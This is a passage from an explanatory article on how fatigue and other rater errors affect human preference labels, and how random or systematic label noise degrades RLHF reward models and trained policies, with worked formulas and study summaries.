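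If all the workers had been equally accurate throughout, chance would have produced about one fall of that size. Less accurate workers' scores vary more, so chance may account for a few of the 18, but it can't explain the largest falls. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. Other workers were accurate on the same images, so a run of hard images can't explain the change.

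But some of the changes don't look like fatigue. Another worker's accuracy dropped to about 15%, little better than guessing, for around 20 images, then recovered. Tiredness wouldn't normally disappear while someone kept working, so a distraction seems more likely. A third worker improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, got worse in the second half and then partly recovered.

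Mou and colleagues selected workers whose accuracy had fallen, so their 18 cases don't show whether big declines were more common than big improvements. The sessions were also fairly short. At five seconds an image, 200 images take 17 minutes, whereas declines in vigilance experiments typically appear within 20 to 35 minutes.

Studies of radiologists cover longer periods. Mou and colleagues cite Alshabibi and colleagues (2020), who studied 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also cite Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021), who compared 117,402 draft reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions that senior staff had reviewed. The drafts generally became less similar to the final reports over the working day.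 Similarity partly recovered around midday, but less so towards the end of the week.

That midday recovery is consistent with a break relieving fatigue. But time of day isn't the same as time spent working, and the cases may change during the day. Lower specificity could also mean that radiologists became more willing to report a possible cancer, rather than worse at recognising one. Mou and colleagues point out that similarity between reports is only an indirect measure of accuracy.

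### Three annotators over ten weeks

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets over ten weeks.

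The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected if people picked labels at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs of labels that match and $k$ is the number of labels to choose from. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, the share of matching pairs therefore fell from about 94% to 68%. More than half of the decline came between the fourth and fifth batches.

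The students' runs of identical labels also got longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Two of the three students accounted for most of the increase. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the students were working on autopilot.

Longer runs can also come from an uneven mix of tweets. If each label is independent of the one before and label $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the total, the average run length is

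$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The finished dataset is roughly 15% positive, 41% negative and 42% neutral, which gives an average run of about 1.6 tweets. A batch with 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive tweets would give 1.9 even if the students judged every tweet carefully. All three students labelled the same tweets, so the mix can't explain why two of them changed more than the third. Those two may have stopped concentrating, or they may have started to interpret "neutral" more broadly.

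Labeling speed did not indicate label quality. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but the biggest drop came early, while agreement was still high. Students also spent about as long on the tweets they agreed about as on the ones they didn't.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for the 2,148 that they labelled more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that people working at the same time are in a similar state and apply similar standards.

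Another possibility is that the students sometimes sat together and discussed the tweets. They couldn't see each other's labels in the software, but near-perfect agreement is surprising for a task in which people often confuse negative and neutral tweets. The students worked closest together in the early batches. If they did discuss the tweets, that would have raised agreement in those batches, and part of the later decline would be a return to the level expected from three people working independently.

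Even if the students did become less careful, fatigue from labelling may not be the reason. The fifth batch coincided with end-of-term deadlines, and the last took a month and ran into the end of the semester. Abdulmumin and colleagues mention a similar decline between batches in NaijaSenti, an earlier dataset of tweets in Nigerian languages, but its creators didn't look into the cause. As in the MTurk study, the changes took place over weeks, but the Setswana team released the time of every label, so other researchers could check whether agreement also fell within individual sittings.

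### How stable averages and individual declines can both be real

The results differ partly because MTurk workers can leave. Only 657 of the 2,674 people who described images and 128 of the 2,179 who wrote questions completed 100 tasks, so the analysis omitted everyone who lost interest sooner. Those who remained could stop for the day whenever they felt tired, which Hata and colleagues suggest may explain their results. If workers do this, the data exclude the hours when their work would have been worst.

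If tired raters quit early, the average accuracy of those who remain can hide a large decline, an effect known as survivorship. Suppose 100 people start work with an accuracy of 90%, and after an hour 40 of them drop to 70%. If everyone stays, average accuracy in the second hour is 82%. If 30 of the 40 tired people leave, it is about 87%, and if all 40 leave, it is still 90%. Raters with a booked slot can't leave as easily as MTurk workers, so results from MTurk may underestimate how much booked raters' work gets worse.

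Practice can hide fatigue too, as it seems to have done in Steinborn and colleagues' arithmetic test. If practice raises a new rater's accuracy by three points during a sitting and tiredness lowers it by three, their measured accuracy stays the same. This explains the steady accuracy of the MTurk workers less convincingly, because many of them had done hundreds of tasks and most of their learning would have been over.

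The difficulty of the task probably matters more. In the drift-diffusion model, the same loss of attention can reduce accuracy much more on a hard item than on an easy one. Halving the rate lowered the rested rater's accuracy from 88% to 73% in the earlier example, but on an easy item with a rate of 2, the same rater's accuracy would fall only from 99.97% to 98.2%. If the model is right, raters could get much more tired without making many more mistakes on simple image labels, so stable accuracy on those labels is weak evidence that raters stay accurate on close comparisons between two good answers.

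An average can hide a few people who get much worse. If each of the 18 CIFAR-10H workers made 20 extra mistakes in the second half of their session, they would add 360 mistakes to about 257,000 labels, or 0.14%. Nobody would notice that in a chart of average accuracy. In a preference project where five people produce half the data, one such person would have a much larger effect.

These studies suggest that most people probably don't get much worse during a short session of easy labelling. They also show that a few people do, including some who pass attention checks. They don't establish what happens when raters make difficult comparisons for several hours, which matters most for preference data.

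### Asking the same person again

Preference labelling rarely has known right answers, so researchers sometimes check consistency by having people judge the same items again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. A model wrote one answer in each pair with access to personal information about them and the other without it. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 51 times (68%).

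This can be converted into a flip rate. If people have settled preferences and each choice has the same independent chance $f$ of being reversed, they will agree with themselves with probability

$$(1-f)^2+f^2$$

The last column of the table uses this formula.

| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Self-agreement | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 29% |
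| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 15% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 20% |

The flip rates may be too high because switching from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a disagreement even though it isn't a reversal. The sample is also small. Treating the 75 comparisons as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 79%, and the true uncertainty is greater because only ten people made them. The gap between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction but is only about 1.4 standard errors.

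Even so, 68% is low. In the summarisation and WebGPT projects, different raters agreed 72% to 73% of the time. The tasks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that raters may often disagree because each rater's own choices vary, rather than because they want different things.

The retest doesn't show that the variation came from fatigue. The original task took only about half an hour, and the researchers had removed people who failed attention checks. Even a fully rested person might respond differently after three days because they had learned the answer to their question, stopped caring about it or changed their mind about how personal they want a chatbot to be.

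### Inconsistent scores and changed verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In 683 cases, someone had scored nearly identical material twice, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

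The researchers then examined 44 PRISM cases in which a person had given very different scores to identical answers. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to measurement problems such as careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled opinion. In one of the four measurement cases, a chatbot had merely repeated the user's words, and the same person scored this 47 once and 1 another time.

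These 44 cases can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the team selected them for their differing scores. The classification also depends on what the answers were about, not when people scored them. For example, one person scored an accurate answer about burying a geocache 89 and later 15. The researchers concluded that the person had no real preference, but someone too tired to read the answer properly could have produced the same two scores.

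Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether inattention could explain the inconsistencies instead. They respond that the inconsistencies also occur among people who pass attention checks, and depend on the wording and type of content. This is a good argument that inattention isn't the whole explanation, but it is weaker against occasional lapses, because nine CIFAR-10H workers passed their attention checks despite a large drop in accuracy.

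Most worryingly, when the researchers removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. If inconsistency were only random noise, removing the least consistent raters shouldn't shift the average in one direction.

Inconsistency may not account for all of the 18.6% figure, because removing people at random would also change some close verdicts. The scale may also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Someone who scores every prompt between 90 and 100 can never give two scores 15 points apart, so they will look both consistent and strict. These were also scores for single prompts, so the link may not apply to comparisons, where a rater can't be strict or lenient with both answers at once.

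The result also isn't evidence of fatigue. The researchers found that demographic, political, psychological and behavioural characteristics did little to explain who was inconsistent. Temporary states such as tiredness could still contribute, but testing this would require knowing how long each person had been working when they gave each score. If inconsistency were equally common in the first and last ten minutes of a sitting, fatigue would be a poor explanation for it.

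### How demanding people find the work

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) reports a study in which eight people rated clips of simulated robots. Each took part for about an hour and scored up to 159 clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, up to 115 clips of a one-legged robot hopping, or both. They then filled in a standard NASA workload questionnaire, with a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high).

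Raters reported an average workload of 2.05, with 2.29 for both mental demand and effort and 1.71 for feeling hurried. An hour of rating clips evidently didn't feel very hard to them. It probably helped that they could replay clips as often as they liked and skip any they were unsure about.

The survey is weak evidence about fatigue. The researchers introduced it partway through the study, so the first three participants never answered it. The others answered only once, at the end, which can't show whether the work became harder over the hour. A task can also tire people because it demands too little, as with the bored participants in Holgado and colleagues' experiments.

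People also scored one clip at a time instead of comparing two. Kharyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which people reported less mental effort when scoring than when comparing, so the workload for comparisons might be higher. The researchers have published everyone's scores and the reward each clip earned in the simulation. If the files preserve the order in which people saw the clips, someone could check whether the scores became less correlated with the rewards over the hour. The test would be rough, because people often disagreed with the simulation's rewards for reasons unrelated to attention.

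### What a direct test would take

Outsiders can't easily check existing preference data for fatigue. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets don't contain the repeated items or timing information needed to check raters' consistency. Robot experiments often don't involve outside raters. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of research from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed preference-learning methods had been tested with people other than their authors.

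A new study could have raters compare a random mix of pairs for two hours, and then ask them to judge some of the earliest and latest pairs again on another day, when they are rested. Suppose a rested rater has a flip rate of 20%, as the formula implied for the ten people above, and two hours of work raises it to 30%. They would agree with their early choices 68% of the time and with their late choices

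$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%$$

of the time. An increase of half in the flip rate therefore lowers self-agreement by only six points, because the rested choices contain errors too. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a team would need about 1,000 repeats of early pairs and 1,000 of late ones, and more if some raters are much less consistent than others.

If each pair of clips takes four seconds to compare, 2,000 repeats would take just over two hours, which a team could divide among several people. The same number of repeats would take more than 330 hours for answers that take 10 minutes to compare, as in WebGPT.

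## What random labelling errors do to a reward model

Nobody has measured how much a long session raises a rater's flip rate, but we can work out what a given rise would do to the reward model. The simplest assumption is that tiredness reverses some choices at random, equally often on every pair and in both directions.

Let $e$ be the flip rate and $p$ the chance that a rater taking full care would pick clip A. The database records A if the rater favours A and doesn't slip, or favours B and does:

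$$P(\text{A recorded}) = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a pair on which careful raters pick A 73% of the time will have A as the label about 68% of the time, and even the most obvious pair will have the right label at most 90% of the time.

The 2017 experiments allowed for some error by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Ibarz and colleagues kept this assumption and wrote the predicted probability of a choice as $0.9p + 0.05$, which is the formula above with $e = 0.05$. A random answer matches the careful one half the time, so the flip rate is 5%, which is at the low end of the mistake rates they observed in human labels.

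The allowance limits the damage from slips on obvious pairs. If a rater makes a choice that the reward model gave a 1% chance, the pull on the scores is 0.15 with the allowance and 0.99 without it.

A team that makes no allowance gets score differences that are too small, even with unlimited labels. The table shows this for two pairs.

| Flip rate | A recorded, true difference 1 | Difference learned | A recorded, true difference 3 | Difference learned |
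|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 | 95% | 3.00 |
| 5% | 71% | 0.89 | 91% | 2.28 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.78 | 86% | 1.83 |
| 20% | 64% | 0.57 | 77% | 1.22 |
| 30% | 59% | 0.37 | 68% | 0.76 |

The better clip still scores higher in every row, and would at any flip rate below 50%. With unlimited labels, random errors would shrink the scores without changing their order. Real projects have limited labels, and errors make each label less informative.

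### The value of a noisy label

Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how precisely data pin down an unknown quantity, in this case the score difference between two clips. For a close pair, one label provides

$$I(e) = \frac{(1-2e)^2}{4}$$

On a close pair, the recorded choice is near 50–50 whatever the flip rate $e$, so flips leave each label about as random as before. But they multiply the effect of a change in the score difference on the recorded probability by $(1-2e)$, and the information in a label depends on the square of that effect. At a flip rate of 5%, a label carries 81% as much information as an error-free label. This falls to 64% at 10% and 36% at 20%, so a label at a 20% flip rate carries about 44% as much information as one at 5%.

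A result for language models has the same form. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They proved that with $n$ labels and $d$ adjustable parameters, the policy's error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

To keep this limit constant as $e$ rises, $n$ must grow by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is 1.23 at a 5% flip rate and 2.78 at 20%. The proof covers a simplified policy and a training method that corrects for a known flip rate. The limit is an upper bound, so the actual loss could be smaller.

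The same flip rate destroys more of the information on clear pairs than on close ones. If careful raters pick A 95% of the time, a label with a 20% flip rate carries only about 10% of the information in a perfect label. We learn from a clear pair by seeing how rarely raters pick the worse clip, and random slips hide those rare choices. However, a tired rater probably makes fewer slips on clear pairs, so the figures for close pairs are a better guide.

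### Whether to buy another hour

Suppose a rater who earns $15 an hour judges 900 pairs in that time. At a flip rate of 5%, the labels are worth 729 perfect ones. If tiredness raises the flip rate to 20%, they are worth 324. The tired hour still adds information, so it may be worth buying if nobody else is available. If someone is, the team should compare what each rater charges for the same amount of information:

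$$\frac{w}{n(1-2e)^2}$$

where $w$ is the hourly wage and $n$ is now the number of labels per hour. By this measure, a rested rater would be the better buy at any wage up to $33.75. Even a newcomer who spent the first half of the hour learning the task and then worked at a 5% flip rate would contribute slightly more than the tired rater, at about 365.

This comparison assumes that training gives less weight to the tired rater's labels. If every label counts equally, the noisy ones dilute the good ones. For close pairs, $n_1$ labels with flip rate $e_1$ and $n_2$ labels with flip rate $e_2$ are together worth

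$$\frac{\left[n_1(1-2e_1)+n_2(1-2e_2)\right]^2}{n_1+n_2}$$

perfect labels. One hour at 5% and one at 20% come to about 1,013, compared with 729 for the first hour alone, so the tired hour is still useful. But if the team already has a large dataset with a flip rate of 5%, an extra hour with a flip rate above 27.5% makes the reward model worse, even if the labels are free. The threshold is the point at which $1-2e$ falls to half its value for the existing labels. For a dataset that already has a 20% flip rate, it is 35%.

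The value of extra labels also depends on how many the project already has. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the best achievable improvement in a policy grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Another 900 labels raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 4.5% if the project has 1,000, but by only 0.04% if it has 100,000. Late in a large project, even an hour from a rested rater may not be worth buying.

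Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the trend continued when 33.6% of the labels differed from the error-free ones. But a large reward model supplied all of those labels, and its errors were mostly on close pairs.

### Errors in the test labels

Tired raters may also label the comparisons that a team uses to test its reward model. If a reward model's true accuracy is $a$ and the test labels have flip rate $f$, its measured accuracy is

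$$f + (1-2f)\,a$$

provided that the raters' errors are unrelated to the model's. A reward model that is right 75% of the time scores 70% when a tenth of the test labels are flipped. Errors also make models harder to tell apart. A rival with a true accuracy of 70% would score 66%, so a five-point gap becomes four.

An increase in wrong test labels can make a reward model's accuracy appear to fall. In the Anthropic project, the final reward model's accuracy was 74% on the earliest data and 67% on the latest. If its true accuracy had been 80% throughout, an increase in the share of flipped test labels from 10% to about 22% would have produced the same decline. It is more likely that the later comparisons were between responses closer in quality.

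### Estimates of the error rate

Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely, even for a single dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, the public dataset from the Anthropic project. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives 10% to 15%, citing the 63% agreement between researchers and raters. That range looks too low for 63% agreement, which would imply an error rate of about 25% for each group if both erred independently and equally often. If the researchers were always right, it would imply 37% for the raters.

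*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports even higher figures for two datasets of a simulated robot hand, where people's choices contradicted the task's true reward in 55% and 60% of comparisons. The researchers call this noise, but random choices would contradict the reward only half the time, so people were probably judging something other than the reward.

The starting error rate matters for experiments in which researchers flip additional labels. If the original flip rate is $b$ and they reverse a random share $s$, the total flip rate $e$ satisfies

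$$1-2e = (1-2b)(1-2s)$$

If 25% of the labels were already wrong, reversing another 10% brings the total to 30%, because some of the reversals correct earlier mistakes.

### Raters seldom notice a reversed choice

Raters who press the wrong key may not notice, even if the next screen shows their choice. Wu tested this with 50 people, who each compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of those choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, told them they had selected it and asked them to explain why. People objected in only 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

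This is choice blindness, in which people don't notice that someone has swapped their stated choice. The original choices weren't necessarily careless. In about a third of cases, the explanation fitted the answer the person had actually picked, which suggests they remembered something about it. The page showed one answer at a time, whereas many labelling tools keep both on the screen. The experiment was too short to test fatigue, but it suggests that asking raters to confirm their choices wouldn't catch most slips.

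### Why accuracy holds up

Researchers usually study how wrong labels affect a reward model by corrupting some labels at random. These experiments measure the effect of a known amount of error. The researchers aren't observing tired raters, so the results can't show how much error fatigue causes or which pairs it affects.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public datasets and trained four kinds of reward model, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. If the peak were 70%, the worst of these would be about 55% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that performance was unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped.

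Wu found a more gradual decline in accuracy after training a small reward model on HH-RLHF. The information lost to label noise explains this decline well. Flipping 10% of the labels leaves 64% of the information, which is like losing about a third of the dataset. If each halving of the information lowers accuracy by 1.7 points, the predicted losses are close to the measured ones.

| Labels flipped | Information left | Predicted loss of accuracy | Measured loss |
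|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 36% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 16% | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0% | Falls to guessing | 17.4 points |

The figure of 1.7 was chosen to fit these results, so the match is only a rough check, but the figure is plausible. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate from the 2020 summarisation project that doubling the data added 1.1 points. These datasets are large enough that losing half the information lowers accuracy only slightly. A project with a few thousand labels would be less able to absorb that loss.

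In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced some raters' labels with random ones, to represent raters who had stopped paying attention "perhaps due to fatigue". The labels were on a seven-step scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with an agreed winner, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, and to 75.7% with half replaced.

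Replacing a quarter of the labels reverses only about 11% of the preferences, because just three of the seven possible labels reverse a given preference. When Afsharrad and colleagues instead moved labels by one step, accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. A tired rater who exaggerates a preference therefore seems to do much less harm than one who guesses.

### Score margins shrink sooner

Wu also measured the average margin by which the reward model scored the preferred answer above the other. As more labels were flipped, this margin shrank much faster than accuracy did. In a curve fitted to the results, the halfway point of this decline is at 16% of labels flipped for the small model, which has 86 million parameters, and 33% for one with 2 billion.

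Shen and colleagues also found that their models' predictions moved towards 50% as labelling errors increased. On one dataset, this improved calibration because the original model had been overconfident. With 30% of labels flipped, the average gap between the model's confidence and its success rate fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

The small model's result fits the flip-rate formula, which predicts that margins halve at a flip rate of 25% for very close pairs and 15% for pairs with a true difference of 3. The larger model's margin halved at a higher flip rate than the formula predicts, but that rate is uncertain because Wu tested no flip rates between 30% and 50%. A model that makes only one pass through the data also may not reach the scores the formula predicts.

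Whether smaller margins matter depends on how the team uses the scores. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that picking the best of several answers requires only the right order, so halving every score doesn't change which answer is picked. But if training subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model, as Ziegler and colleagues' did, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the penalty, and the policy changes less. A team can fix this by rescaling the scores, as Ibarz and colleagues did throughout training. Rescaling can't restore the lost information, because it also enlarges the random errors in the scores.

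### Effects on the trained policy

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of noise on the policy itself. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, corrupted them, and trained a smaller language model on the corrupted preferences with DPO. They counted how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's.

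Noise affected their results mostly at high error rates, although they describe the results as highly sensitive to it, which seems to contradict Shen and colleagues. Below a 30% error rate, another 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, while above 40% it could lower the win rate by 20 to 30. Training still improved the model even with 45% of the preferences wrong.

The information formula predicts this pattern. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% leaves a little over half of the information, but raising it from 40% to 45% leaves only a quarter, and at 50% there is none. The two studies therefore agree fairly well that moderate random error does limited damage and that performance collapses near 50%. However, Gao and colleagues started with labels that were correct by definition and corrupted them, whereas many of the human labels in HH-RLHF were already wrong.

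In Wu's test of policy quality, the reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The benefit of this selection shrank as labelling errors increased and disappeared at a 50% error rate. The corrupted models' own scores still kept rising as they had more answers to choose from, so a team watching only those scores would have thought the selection was working. Wu judged the answers with the uncorrupted reward model. This favoured that model's own choices, so the true decline may be less steep than the measured one.

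The training method can also change how much errors harm a reward model. Sun, Shen and Ton varied the error rate from 5% to 38% and compared Bradley-Terry reward models with simpler ones that predict whether an answer will win from that answer alone. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but their performance fell more as errors increased.

For clips, the best evidence comes from Ibarz and colleagues, who added mistakes to synthetic labels in nine Atari games. Error rates of 5% to 10%, which they had seen in human labels, had a minor effect in most games but a serious one in Montezuma's Revenge.

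The scarcity of points in that game may be one reason. In most pairs of clips, no points are scored, so the correct label is a tie. Suppose 340 of 6,800 pairs (5%) show a difference in points. If raters mistakenly label 5% of the ties as preferences, they add 323 false preferences, almost as many as the real ones. An overall error rate of 5% can therefore mean a much higher error rate among the labels that state a preference.

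### Errors on close pairs

Real labelling errors aren't spread evenly across pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. The drift-diffusion model also predicts that tiredness adds more mistakes on hard pairs than on easy ones.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it matters which pairs are mislabelled. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward model lost nearly all of its signal, but reversing the 30% with the largest margins left the signal largely intact. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in harm between errors spread evenly over all pairs and errors concentrated on close ones, at the same overall error rate.

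The difference may be that Wu reversed every close pair, which teaches the reward model the opposite of what raters think. Gao and colleagues' errors were random. A rater who is too tired to judge a close pair would probably guess, and be right half the time. If tiredness made someone guess on the closest 30% of pairs and had no effect on the others, about 15% of their labels would be wrong. The reward model would learn nothing from that person about close pairs, which become more common as the policy improves.

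## When tired raters err in the same direction

A tired rater who picks the longer answer whenever the choice is hard does more harm than one who guesses, because those choices train the reward model to score longer answers higher. If many raters do this, the labels contain a shared bias, an error in one direction that collecting more labels doesn't remove.

Suppose the shorter of two answers is slightly better, but tired raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. Collecting 100,000 labels instead of 1,000 only gives a more precise estimate of this mistaken preference. Majority voting makes the error more common. A single rater is wrong 60% of the time, but the majority is wrong 65% of the time with three raters and 98% of the time with 101.

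A bias shared by tired raters can put the worse answer ahead, whereas random flips leave the better answer ahead at any flip rate below 50%. Suppose careful raters choose the shorter answer 55% of the time and tired raters choose it 25% of the time. If half the labels come from tired raters, the shorter answer's recorded share is 40%.

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by reversing labels in HH-RLHF, either at random or by length to make shorter answers appear better. The table shows the accuracy of a language model trained on these labels with DPO.

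| Flip rate | Random flips | Flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping labels by length did much more damage than flipping them at random, at every rate. Accuracy was lower with 10% of labels flipped than with 30%, which suggests that results vary by several points between runs, so the exact size of the damage is uncertain. Cho and colleagues also tested Dr. DPO, a training method designed to tolerate wrong labels. It beat ordinary DPO at every rate of random flips, but did worse than guessing once 20% of labels were flipped by length.

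*Beyond correlation* (2024) points out that agreement measures aren't designed to detect systematic errors. A shared bias can even raise agreement. If two raters each independently pick the longer of two equally good answers 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of pairs, compared with 50% if they guessed.

### From a small shift to a larger one

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, model how a change in raters' state could affect a trained policy. Suppose raters make a fraction $f$ of the labels in an altered state, which changes their chance of preferring answer A by $d$. If the chance would otherwise be $p_0$, the average over all labels is

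$$(1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0+d) = p_0 + fd$$

The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of them leaves the average shift of $fd$ unchanged.

In one of their examples, 20% of labels come from raters in an altered state, and the state shifts choices by 15 percentage points. The average shift is 3 points. If raters would otherwise split evenly, they now choose A 53% of the time, and a reward model that fits their choices exactly learns a score difference of

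$$\ln\frac{0.53}{0.47} \approx 0.12$$

One tired rater would struggle to cause a shift of that size. Someone who made 10% of all labels, and was tired for half of them, would have to lean towards A by 60 points. If many tired raters lean towards A, each can lean much less and still produce the same shift.

Policy training can then enlarge the shift. Ziegler and colleagues penalize the policy for departing from the original model, with a penalty of strength $\beta$. Under this penalty, a score shift of 0.12 multiplies the ideal policy's odds of writing A instead of B by $e^{0.12/\beta}$. The table assumes that the policy would otherwise write A and B equally often.

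| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Chance of A rather than B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

At a penalty of 1, the policy favours A exactly as much as the raters did. At weaker penalties, it favours A more than they did. It would exaggerate a genuine 53% preference by the same amount, so nothing at this stage distinguishes the bias from a real preference. The figures describe an ideal policy, and real training may stop well short of it.

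### Why 1,000 raters can count as 48

Raters often work in groups that share an employer, a schedule and a set of tasks, which may make their labels more alike. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey statistics to show the cost. With $N$ raters in equal groups of $n$, each making one label, the effective number of independent raters is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

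Here $\rho$ is the correlation between labels from the same group. It is 0 if group membership makes no difference and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same label. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the denominator is 20.9 and the effective number of raters is about 48. This formula adjusts for similarity between raters, whereas the earlier estimate that WebGPT's 56 contractors were equivalent to at most 18 was based on their unequal workloads.

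Hiring more raters into the same five groups barely helps. Ten times as many would raise the effective number only from 48 to 50. Dividing the original 1,000 raters into 50 groups of 20 would raise it to about 345, if the correlation within groups stayed the same.

Correlation reduces precision, but it doesn't cause the bias. With 1,000 independent labels split about evenly, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and it rises to 7.2 points when correlation reduces the effective number of labels to 48. The shift in the example is 3 points in both cases, but it is much harder to distinguish from chance in the clustered data.

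Suppose some groups lean towards long answers and others lean equally towards short ones. Labels within each group are correlated, but the errors cancel once there are enough groups. If every group leans towards long answers, adding groups doesn't remove the bias. A project with only five groups could lean one way overall by chance, which would look the same in its data as a bias that all tired raters share.

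### What would weaken the hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis with illustrative values, not estimates. Nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters, and the paper gives no direct evidence that raters' states have shifted preference labels. It also concerns sustained distress rather than ordinary tiredness. They predict that distressed raters will come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. The distress might carry over from moderating harmful content, or come from reading prompts about abuse or self-harm while comparing answers. The same formulas apply to tired raters only if tiredness pushes their choices in a consistent direction.

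Any of these findings would weaken the hypothesis:

- Raters' choices stay stable over time, after allowing for prompt topic, model version and changes to the instructions.
- Individual raters' choices don't drift within a session.
- An apparent drift disappears after allowing for simple facts about how the work was organised.

Testing the predicted link between exposure and preference requires companies' private records of individual raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study of three training stages of an open model, Tülu 3, to see whether they can reliably measure a validating style in its answers. They acknowledge that even a clear result wouldn't show that raters' distress caused the style.

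### Shortcuts tired raters might take

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists declining attention among the causes of rater mistakes and separately notes that different raters can make the same mistakes. However, its example of a correlated mistake comes from the goal raters were given, not from tiredness. Nobody has shown that preference raters use a particular shortcut more often as they tire.

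The most plausible error for tired raters to share is choosing the longer answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that raters who are mentally fatigued or don't care may fall back on a rule that longer is better, but it gives no data for this. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual answers, people chose the longer answer slightly more often, and this preference grew with the difference in length up to about 100 words. But the longer answers may have been better, and the analysis didn't consider how long people had been working. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French public website for comparing chatbots, warns that some users may not read both answers and may judge by length, tone or formatting. Those users chose to visit the site, so they may behave differently from tired paid raters.

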